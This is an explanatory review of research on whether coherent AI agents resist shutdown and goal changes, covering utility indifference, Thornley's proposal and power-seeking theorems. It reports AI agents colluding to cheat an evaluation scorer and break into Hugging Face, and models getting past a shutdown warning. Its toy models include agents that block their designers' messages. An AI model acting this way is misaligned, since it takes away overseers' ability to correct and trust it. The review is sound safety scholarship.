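Bales mainly asks whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as cognitively capable as a human, would make itself unexploitable. The argument from exploitation does not cover the continuity axiom, because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate it. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and will also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This may be unwise, but the agent reduces its risk each time it pays, so it does not face a guaranteed loss.

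For the other axioms, Bales compares advantages and disadvantages. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every member is consistent. For example, a three-member board has circular preferences if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Presumably the danger from such preferences is small in practice or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

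An exploitable preference does no harm until someone discovers it and can exploit it. People who want to exploit an AGI could also lie to it, threaten it or outwit it on the stock market, and these methods work just as well against a perfect expected utility maximiser. Consistency also has drawbacks, because exact maximisation is computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes enough states of the world, and the effort designers put into consistency could go into other abilities.

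An agent that wants to protect its present preferences can have a reason *not* to make them coherent. Suppose an AGI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To give the successor transitive preferences, it has to change one of the three. If the successor prefers A to C, the successor may pay to swap C for A, and the original AGI would see this as paying to make things worse. The argument for resistance usually assumes that coherence and goal preservation support each other, but in this case they conflict.

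Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will push AGI some way towards expected utility maximisation, particularly in common situations and those where exploitation is a serious risk. But he adds that this predicts nothing unless something also restricts the utility function. If we already knew that a system gained one unit of utility for every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time, we could plausibly predict that it would seek resources and its own survival.

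### Grace's force towards coherence

Grace argues that critics have concluded too much from the fact that any behaviour fits some utility function. In the AI Impacts essay, she points out that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also distinguishes behaving in a way that an observer can rationalise from being coherent given the preferences and beliefs one actually has.

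Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could say the program likes this exact sequence of purchases. But if the program has separate tendencies to favour gym membership, better membership and saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards, and there is a reason to change it.

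Grace describes three ways such a reason could have an effect. The agent might reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it might make it more coherent, or more coherent agents might beat it in competition. She expects an agent that reforms its preferences to end up with ones close to those it started with. An agent that is indifferent between a red ball and anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably come to value a red ball at about twelve blue ones, and is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades. It will then waste less and so pursue its aims more effectively. Grace infers that coherence pressure makes agents more goal-directed on average. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and humans still violate independence in the Allais paradox.

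Grace's account doesn't imply that reform would remove an agent's willingness to shut down. She grants that an agent which values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not incoherent, and so has no obvious internal reason to change. The same is true of a robot that wants to work when its suspend light is off and to stand still when the light is on. If its desire to fill cauldrons conflicts with its desire to comply, Grace's prediction about the red balls suggests that it will settle on a consistent compromise, which could favour either desire.

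In a reply under the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts essay, Shah wrote that the argument works for an agent that already cares about things, if those things are likely to be fairly simple. He objected to inferring from intelligence alone that an agent cares about anything. For example, he doubted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about things in the relevant sense.

Grace then separated "weakly" having goals, where a system has some drive towards something at least some of the time, from "strongly" having them, where it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence pressure can move a system from weak goals to strong ones but probably has no effect on a system with no goals. Grace afterwards wrote a summary, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which Shah approved.

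Ngo made the more basic objection that Grace's argument depends on internal preferences, but nobody has a good account of what these are in a real system. Her own tentative definition, he noted, relies on behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when the points run out. Theorems about health points might be true in a class of games and still be a poor guide to human health. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, replied that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo accepted this but said that a surgeon who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong. He thinks researchers who reason about AGI design in terms of utilities make a similar mistake.

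### Grouping trajectories by what anyone cares about

In a comment on Ngo's 2019 essay on coherence, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed defining utility over something between snapshots and full trajectories. Dai reads Yudkowsky as saying that a process which optimises an agent will detect and correct behaviour that is a loss by that process's standard. Dai therefore defines utility over groups of trajectories, putting trajectories in the same group if no optimisation process in the part of the universe that can affect us is likely to distinguish between them.

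If a robot twitches in a random sequence R, and nobody cares whether it follows R or another random sequence R′, then both sequences belong to the same group and must have the same utility. The robot still fits a utility function, because R is as good as any other sequence in its group. But that function can't reward only the exact sequence the robot follows, as the original construction did.

In reply, Ngo endorsed Shah's remark that an argument about which agents people would build relies on empirical facts, and that coherence theorems then add little. Dai's proposal makes the claim about optimised agents less trivial, but it still allows such agents to comply with shutdown. People care a great deal whether an AI system stops when asked, so trajectories in which it complies and those in which it refuses fall into different groups, and a utility function over groups can reward compliance.

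The discussion also showed that Yudkowsky's view depends heavily on optimisation, as distinct from intelligence. He has allowed that someone might build a powerful system by running a fixed set of algorithms on a great deal of computing power and preventing it from improving itself. But he gave a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to decide humanity's future will have undergone strong and general optimisation.

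### The 2026 exchange about training

The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments on Shah's essay. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, wrote that Shah had missed the point of the money pump. In the commenter's view, the pump illustrates in theory what happens in practice, where almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles. Natural selection does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. One can imagine an agent with an infinitely strong preference for histories that contain circular trades, but the commenter argued that training would "crush out" such a preference. The commenter cited an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories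 would have been too incoherent to do this.

The reply, apparently from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, divided the argument into two parts:

- Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason still to be given.
- If outcomes are what matters to an agent, and it is highly competent, it will pursue dangerous means such as gaining power.

On this analysis, Shah showed only that the argument needs both parts. An agent might want to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment, and such an agent would not seek power even if it were very competent. The replier accepted training as a good reason for the first part, especially reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final result is correct. He strongly expects that powerful AI systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he said that Yudkowsky's earlier writing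 tended to assume this without argument, and that the lack of a proof leaves open a possibility that matters for making AI systems safe.

Another participant accepted Shah's proof but called his essay's title false and misleading. The title denies that coherence arguments entail goal-directed behaviour. Developers already train AI systems roughly to maximise reward, which this participant thought was enough for the argument to succeed. A defender of the title replied that coherence does imply goal-directedness if "coherent" means effective at bringing about future outcomes, but only because that definition already includes goal-directedness.

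The appeal to training is a better argument than the appeal to theorems, because it gives a mechanism. But training removes a preference only if acting on that preference lowers the score. Suppose the cauldron robot can fill one cauldron a minute in a ten-minute training run, and the grader awards a point for each. A robot that keeps emptying and refilling the same cauldron will score badly, and training will change it. The effect on compliance with the suspend button depends on the set-up:

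| Training set-up | Score if the robot complies | Score if it refuses | What training favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody presses the button | 10 | 10 | neither |
| Someone presses it after two minutes | 2 | 10 | refusing |
| The same, with a penalty of 10 for refusing | 2 | 0 | complying |

Grading by outcomes alone can teach a system to resist (second row), but only if shutdown requests come up in training and obeying them lowers its score. If no requests come up, both dispositions get the same score, and what the robot does when someone first presses the button depends on how its training generalises. The third row also describes reinforcement learning, but there the grader scores an action as well as a result.

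The LessWrong essay *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...* proposes training of the third kind. In its example, one trading program maximises only profit. A second program gets utility 1 for copying the first whenever the first would act legally, and for making no trade whenever the first would break the law. The second program is a coherent maximiser and nearly as profitable, but it doesn't treat the law as an obstacle. One crude way to build it is to train the first program and then train the second to imitate it with the legal constraint added, which might roughly double the cost. Companies would have reason to pay this, since few of them want a system that might risk all their digital resources.

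The essay also identifies the weak points of this plan. Profits are visible every day, while courts may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so feedback about results is much cheaper to get than feedback about conduct. As systems become more capable, it will be harder for humans to tell whether they obey a rule such as "don't deceive us". Competing companies might decide not to pay the extra cost. These problems make outcome-focused systems more likely, but they depend on engineering and incentives, which could change.

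### What the Hugging Face incident shows

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed outside account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Most or all of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face had started on tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit flaws in software. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept it. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the attack seemed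 mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked.

This is good evidence that training can produce systems that keep pursuing a result by varied means despite many obstacles. Such behaviour is goal-directed in the ordinary sense and hard to reconcile with the idea that trained agents might just as well have arbitrary preferences over histories.

The incident provides much less evidence about why the agents behaved this way. According to a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong, the investigators could not query the model behind most of the activity, and their remit excluded how and why the behaviour arose. They estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit by the intended route, which may have encouraged cheating. METR has called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training produces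 them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The incident also did not test whether the agents would resist shutdown or a change of goals. Some considered putting their own runs at risk to help other agents, so pursuing results did not always lead them to protect themselves. One agent recognised what was happening, reasoned "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it", and took no part. An agent that wants to pass its tests but refuses certain means is no less coherent than one that will use any means.

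## Models of agents that can accept or resist a change of goal

According to premise 3 of the argument for resistance, an agent that maximises a utility function protects that function from change. For some explicit maximisers, this follows from a short calculation that makes further assumptions. Most proposals for agents that accept correction work by dropping one of these assumptions.

### Judging a change by the present goal

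Suppose an explicit maximiser has utility function u, and someone wants to replace it with u′. Write V(π) for the expected utility, by the standard of u, of following policy π from now on. If the agent keeps u, it will follow a policy π₁ that makes V as high as possible. If it accepts u′, it will follow a policy π₂ that is best by the standard of u′. No policy has a higher V than π₁, so

V(π₁) ≥ V(π₂).

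By the standard of u, accepting is therefore never better than keeping u, and it is worse unless π₂ is as good as π₁. If resisting subtracts c from V(π₁), the agent resists whenever V(π₁) − V(π₂) is greater than c.

For example, suppose an agent makes one paperclip a day for ten days and its utility is the number of clips. On day 3, its designers ask to change its goal to making staples. If it accepts, it makes no more clips and ends with 2. If it resists, it loses day 3 but works on all the other days, and ends with 9. In the notation above, keeping the goal is worth eight more clips, the new goal is worth none, and resisting loses one, so the agent resists. It would also resist being switched off on day 3, because that would leave it with the same 2 clips.

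The calculation assumes that the agent judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how the change would alter its behaviour. It also assumes that this function assigns no intrinsic value to accepting or refusing a change. Omohundro's argument for goal protection implicitly relies on the same assumptions.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, vary the first two assumptions. In their model, an agent chooses two things at every step: an ordinary action, and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. It can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real system could do. They define three types of agent:

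- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its present utility function and predicts that the modified policy will choose its actions.

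Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it gets one point per win and expects to win 50 of its next 100 games, but would win none if it stopped caring about the result. With these invented numbers, the three agents value the command as follows:

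| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 | types the command |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 | either |
| Realistic | 50 | 0 | plays on |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant function is optimal because it gives the highest total any policy could achieve. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only turn itself into agents that act optimally by its original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. It may still make harmless modifications, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

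All three agents maximise some expected total, but only the realistic agent reliably protects its goal, so maximisation alone doesn't imply goal protection. Everitt and colleagues warn that building an agent to optimise its momentary utility at each step, as in reinforcement learning, gives it an incentive to modify itself. After giving itself the constant utility function, such an agent might care only about surviving, or it might not care whether anyone switches it off. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions would lead to each outcome.

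The theorem about realistic agents concerns changes that an agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues also state that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly specified utility function, but their model doesn't include designers who can make that correction. The paperclip calculation includes such designers in a simple case. Everitt and colleagues also expect realistic agents to interfere with their own learning. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value would have a reason to stop learning, and one that sometimes explores by trying random actions would have a reason to stop exploring.

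The third assumption holds throughout Everitt and colleagues' model. Their utility functions take a history of ordinary actions and observations with all self-modifications deleted, so no function can assign extra utility to accepting a rewrite. They could have allowed functions that penalise self-modification, but they wanted to show that a realistic agent doesn't need the penalty. It would also be hard to write a penalty that spared beneficial changes.

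This limits what the theorem shows about utility over trajectories. Everitt and colleagues knew how flexible such utilities are, and gave Shah's construction two years before Shah did. But they used it only to show that an agent can bring about any change of policy by changing its utility function. They did not let the utility function reward the change itself.

### Utility functions that penalise resistance

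Suppose the paperclip agent has a third option. On day 1, it can make its clip and also block its designers' messages, so that the request never arrives. It then makes 10 clips. The table compares its three options under three utility functions.

| What the agent does | Number of clips | Clips, but 0 for any trajectory with resistance | Utility indifference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks the request in advance | 10 | 10 | 10 |
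| Receives the request and resists | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Receives the request and accepts | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Under the function in the third column, once the request has arrived, accepting scores 2 and resisting scores 0. But blocking the request scores highest, because the agent then has nothing to resist. A history-dependent function of this type came up in the discussion of Alex Turner's essay *Corrigibility can be VNM-incoherent*. *Corrigibility* means an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.

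By Dreier's reasoning, an agent that makes clips until someone asks for staples satisfies the axioms if outcomes include the request. But the agent in the third column, which blocks its designers' messages, satisfies them too.

A designer could count blocking messages as resistance, but the agent might then persuade its designers that no change is needed, or hide the behaviour that would prompt one. Thornley points out that whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on what people want. An agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, unlike one that avoids it by satisfying its user. The repaired version of Shah's construction has no such gaps, but writing it down requires knowing what the agent should do after every possible history. A clause about deferring to people would be shorter, but it would still lengthen the utility function, which matters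 if only simple functions count.

The last column uses a method called utility indifference, which Nate Soares and colleagues analyse in *Corrigibility* (2015), building on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. The agent has a normal utility function N, which applies if nobody makes the request, and another function S, which applies if somebody does and rewards compliance. The method adds a compensating amount θ to S:

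θ = E[N | no request] − E[S | request].

In the example, N is the number of clips, and S is 2 for accepting and 0 for resisting. The compensation is 10 − 2 = 8, so accepting scores 10 and resisting scores 8.

The agent calculates θ separately for each thing it might do before the request. If p is the probability of a request after some action, the action's expected utility is

(1 − p) × E[N | no request] + p × (E[S | request] + θ) = E[N | no request].

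The result does not depend on the probability p, so the agent gains nothing by making a request more or less likely. If blocking the messages took a day, the agent would score 9 for blocking them and 10 for leaving them alone, so it would leave them alone.

In the table, however, blocking gives the same utility as accepting, so the agent might do either. It also has no reason to repair its message system if the system breaks, because it expects the same utility whether or not a request can reach it. Utility indifference removes the agent's motive to resist but doesn't give it a motive to help, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair such safety measures and to avoid deceiving its programmers.

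### Byrnes on future states and other preferences

Byrnes thinks that a utility function over future states is the wrong place to look for corrigibility. In his terms, an agent with preferences purely about future states chooses between two plans by comparing the world after each plan is over, usually long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way, such as whether we can switch off an AI system whenever we want. The function in utility indifference also depends on more than future states. In the version of Soares and colleagues, it takes the agent's first action, an observation and the agent's second action as inputs.

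Byrnes sketches an agent that scores each plan on two ideas, "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and combines the scores. A plan that takes power from people now and returns it in fifty years doesn't fit the second idea, because humans would end up in control without having remained in control. The agent can also mark down a plan in which people's messages to it are blocked, without needing a list of forbidden acts, as long as its idea of control is good enough to recognise that people who can't reach it have lost some control.

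For this agent, goal protection helps the designers. A plan to delete the score for human control would get a low score for human control, so the agent would reject it for the same reason that the clip counter rejects staples. If a realistic agent already defers to people, it will try to keep its deference.

One objection is that preferences over final states can't be distinguished from preferences over trajectories if the final state includes a complete logbook of events. Byrnes replies with two extreme cases. If the agent can alter the logbook, it will, and so it will behave like any other agent that pursues a future state. If nobody can alter the logbook, its contents are equivalent to the trajectory, and it is more helpful to describe the agent as caring about trajectories.

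He accepts that some utility function over distant future states would reward corrigible behaviour throughout, because the laws of physics are reversible and the final positions of all the atoms determine the earlier history. But nobody could write such a function down. The distinction therefore depends on which descriptions are practical, which the axioms don't determine.

The same critic pointed out that the distinction between states and trajectories depends on the timescale. A history lesson is a single state in a school timetable but a long trajectory for someone following the argument. Byrnes replied by treating the distinction as a matter of degree. An agent that cares about the state of the world in ten years will probably seek power, whatever state it wants. An agent that cares only about the next five seconds will seek power much less, and one that cares only about what it is doing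 now won't seek it at all.

The critic also thought that an agent that plans effectively would find plans that fool whatever mechanism recognises human control. Byrnes compares the agent to Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She judges plans by her own understanding of them, so she would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe the forest was safe. This fairly answers the worry about self-deception, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's idea of control matches ours. Sally and a colleague who shares her goal might disagree about twenty strange hypothetical cases, and a powerful agent could bring such cases about. Byrnes regards this as an open problem.

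Byrnes expects useful AI systems to need long-range plans, for instance to do original research, but he claims that an agent can have both preferences about future states and preferences of other kinds. He notes that humans had both when they invented rocket engines. This weakens any inference that an agent good at reaching future states has no other preferences.

### Thornley's same-length preferences

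Thornley's 2025 proposal drops the completeness axiom to address a difficulty that he and Soares's group had each stated as a theorem: under fairly weak conditions, an agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when it shuts down.

Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between a short trajectory with 5 clips and a long one with 9. If the long one improves to 10 clips, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown. If the short one improves to 6 clips instead, the agent prefers that and may try to get itself shut down. The agent is neutral about shutdown only when it is exactly indifferent between the two trajectories, which will seldom happen.

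Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, where a trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and lacks a preference between any two of different lengths. He defines lacking a preference by behaviour, as choosing between the two at random.

Such an agent has no preference between the short trajectory with 5 clips and the long one with 9, or between the short trajectory and a long one with 10. But it prefers 10 clips to 9 when the length is the same. A utility function can't represent this, because it would have to give both long trajectories the same utility as the short one, yet give the one with 10 clips more utility than the one with 9. The agent has preferential gaps like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, except that no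 improvement is large enough to close them.

The main theorem combines this condition with several others that Thornley expects of any competent agent. The most important is that an agent that lacks a preference between some lotteries won't pay to shift probability between them. In his example, an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel. If you lack a preference between any of the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

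The theorem applies when two options, X and Y, give some probability to each of the same finite set of lengths. The agent then chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X, l) > Σ u(Y, l),

where the sums run over the possible lengths l, and u(X, l) is the expected utility of X given that the trajectory has length l. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the option in question. Thornley's agent leaves these probabilities out, so it has no motive to make a longer trajectory more likely.

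One of his examples can be set out as follows:

| Option | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected clips | Sum over lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | 1 clip (probability 0.9) | 3 clips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 clips (probability 0.1) | 2 clips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 | 2 |

An agent that maximises expected clips resists shutdown, but Thornley's agent allows it, because at either length it makes one fewer clip if it resists. Thornley also considers whether his agent might choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown, since it chooses at random between lengths. He replies that a competent agent never rules out any length, so its realistic options are always lotteries over the same lengths, and the theorem applies to them.

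Thornley's agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect how long it will run. It is a fitted maximiser in a loose sense, since an observer could describe its choices by attributing that false belief to it. Before any request, an agent with utility indifference behaves as if no request will come, whereas Thornley's agent can allow for early shutdown in its plans but won't give anything up to prevent it.

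The guarantee applies only when resisting shutdown would get the agent less of what it wants at some trajectory length and no more at any length. Thornley thinks this condition nearly always holds, because resisting takes time and energy. The condition fails if the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the shutdown button. It can also fail if an agent that resisted and survived would take this as evidence that it is powerful enough to make many more paperclips.

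The agent may also be reckless. Suppose it is trying to earn money for its user and can either work for $1, with a 1% chance of being shut down early, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down early. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100. The expected amounts are $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but stealing earns a dollar more at each trajectory length, whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that people could then shut it down and retrain it.

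Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this drawback is serious. He considers a simple game in which an agent collects coins. The game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Ordinary training often teaches an agent to press the button and collect both available coins. Thorstad also discusses neutral agents, which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. These agents choose at random between the short game and the long one, and would still do so if the long game offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Outside such games, an agent would rarely choose so directly between lengths, but the stealing example shows that the drawback would partly remain.

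The proposal is also limited to shutdown and does not cover every modification. In the paperclip example, the agent runs for ten days whether it accepts the staple goal, resists it or blocks the request. Because these trajectories are all the same length, an agent with Thornley's preferences that wants clips would still resist. Its designers would have to switch it off before changing its goal.

### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

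The models so far take an agent's way of evaluating the future as given. Many people who worry about AI make a more general claim, called instrumental convergence, that many different final goals favour the same means, such as survival and keeping one's goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that this holds for keeping one's goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence is supposed to follow from means-rationality alone.

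They argue that if the paperclip agent accepts the staple goal on day 3, it is at no time irrational about means. It makes no clips from then on, but it no longer has the goal of making clips, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The claim is only that abandoning the goal isn't irrational.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and is giving up a necessary means to it.

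Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. Any failure then comes after Marian has lost the goal, so she never fails at a goal she has. The critic answered that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, and that failing to achieve the goal isn't what makes someone irrational.

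The disagreement affects how failures are counted in the paperclip example. If every day without a clip is a failure, accepting the staple goal leads to eight failures and resisting leads to one. If only days on which the agent still *wants* clips can be failures, accepting leads to none. This second count would also give an agent a reason to drop any goal that became difficult.

One commenter thought this was the same as the hedonistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues. Southan disagreed, because the argument doesn't predict that agents will modify themselves and isn't about what would satisfy them. Another commenter contrasted agents that add up future value by their present standards with agents that use whatever standards they will have at the time. This commenter expected developers to build the first kind, since humans and current AI systems seem to work that way and nobody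 has a good plan for building useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it is a prediction about likely designs, while instrumental convergence was meant to cover any superintelligence, however alien.

The critic seems right about Marian if her goal is that the wall should be blue, whether or not she still cares about it tomorrow. Most goals that people fear in AI systems have this form. But a final goal need not have it, so an argument from rationality alone needs the further assumption that the agent judges the future by its present goal. A realistic agent will protect its goal even if Southan, Ward and Semler are correct, because its decision rule compares 9 clips with 2, regardless of whether choosing 2 would be irrational.

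### What a request to stop changes

Thorstad looks for missing premises in arguments that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The argument from instrumental convergence shows at most that survival helps with many individual goals. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and survival can help with one while harming another. An existential catastrophe would also set back many goals. To show that such an agent is hard to build, the argument needs premises about what an agent's goals are and how much weight each has relative to the others.

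Thorstad makes a related objection to Thornley's 2024 theorem. The theorem concerns an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six conditions, if the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it tries to do to the button.

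According to Thorstad, this describes what the agent wants when nobody has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the things he finds on walks but drops them when told to, so his preference given the command differs from his preference without it. A request to stop could change an AI agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, particularly if people can say how worried they are. It also changes the histories the agent is choosing between. An agent that respects people's wishes may be indifferent to interfering with a button nobody cares about, but still object to interfering after someone has asked it to shut down.

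Both replies depend on the agent's utility function. For an agent that cares only about the number of clips, the designers' request is no evidence that resisting would lead to fewer clips. An agent that wants whatever people want would treat the request as relevant evidence, but Byrnes describes how it might still refuse to shut down, take its overseer's brain apart to learn exactly what the overseer prefers, and then bring that about. The second reply requires a utility function that gives weight to how the agent treats requests. A utility function over trajectories can do this, but the axioms don't require it to.

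Thorstad recognises that defenders could supply the missing premise by showing that agents will badly misunderstand human preferences, or care little about them, even when people state them emphatically. Thornley argues that it is difficult to build an agent that always does what we want. Thorstad thinks this is much weaker than the required premise, since a dog that sometimes disobeys its owner is still very unlikely to eat him.

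Experiments also show that the wording of instructions affects whether models resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got past the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. With an added instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to let the shutdown happen.

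Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence about catastrophes, since the task was harmless and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. The results also count against describing o3 or GPT-5 as having only a preference for finishing the problems, because a clear request would not reduce the value of finishing. A preference for following instructions, which depends on what people said earlier in the trajectory, fits better. But the models' behaviour without the extra instruction shows that such a preference doesn't guarantee compliance when instructions conflict.

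Finally, Thorstad criticises an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations an agent never met in training. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training. Thorstad objects that training also shapes behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one, although many reward functions that fit its training would reward stealing it.

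## Counting how many utility functions favour survival

A maximiser can have a utility function that rewards compliance, so the axioms don't imply that every maximiser resists shutdown. It would still be worrying if most utility functions favoured survival, because someone who built a maximiser without control over its utility function would then probably get one that resists.

J. Dmitri Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one act and infinitely many favour the other. The word "most" therefore needs a definition. Turner takes a single utility function, shuffles its values among the outcomes in every possible way, and counts how many of the shuffled versions favour each option.

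### Shuffling the values in a small tree

Suppose a robot watches a screen of four black pixels. It first chooses whether to live or die. If it lives, it then turns one pixel white. If it dies, the screen stays black. There is one possible observation history after dying and four after living.

A utility function that gives 1 to one of these five histories and 0 to the rest can be shuffled into five versions, one for each place the 1 could go. Four of them favour living. A function with five different values can be shuffled into 120 versions. The highest value falls on the death history in 24 of them and on a living history in the other 96, which is again 4/5.

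The same bound holds for any starting function. If a version strictly prefers dying, swapping the value of the death history with the value of any one living history gives a version that strictly prefers living. Each version that strictly prefers dying allows four such swaps, and no two swaps give the same result, so at least four times as many versions strictly prefer living as strictly prefer dying. At least 4/5 of the versions therefore *weakly* prefer living, meaning they rank it no lower than dying. With n living histories and one death history, the bound is n/(n + 1).

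In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) used shuffling to study reward functions that depend on the current state. They define a state's power as roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent in that state could expect from then on, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has power 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

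These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Shuffling deals with this by comparing each choice of reward functions with its own rearrangements. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), likens this to a vote among the rearrangements on which of two states has more power. If one state offers a copy of everything the other offers, plus something else, it has more power under at least as many rearrangements as the other does.

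In one of their examples, an agent can enter a shutdown state or either of two small rooms. They prove that if the agent maximises its long-run average reward, at least half of the versions of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the bound to three-quarters, because only one of the four states where the agent can stay for ever is shutdown.

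Turner and Tadepalli also show that the agent need not be a maximiser. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways, one of which is dying at once. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A maximiser chooses to die in the two cases where dying is worth 10, and an agent that minimises utility chooses to die in the two where dying is worth 0. Both avoid immediate death in two-thirds of the cases because two of the three endings require staying alive.

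### What changes when actions count

Now suppose the utility function depends on actions as well as observations, and the dead robot still issues one of four commands, though nothing carries it out. The screen stays black whichever command it issues, but each command now gives a different history, so there are four histories on each branch.

Swapping the values of the two whole branches turns every version of the utility function that strictly prefers dying into one that strictly prefers living, and vice versa, so the two groups are the same size and there is no overall preference for living. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for a typical utility function of this kind looks like the random twitching of the robot in Shah's example.

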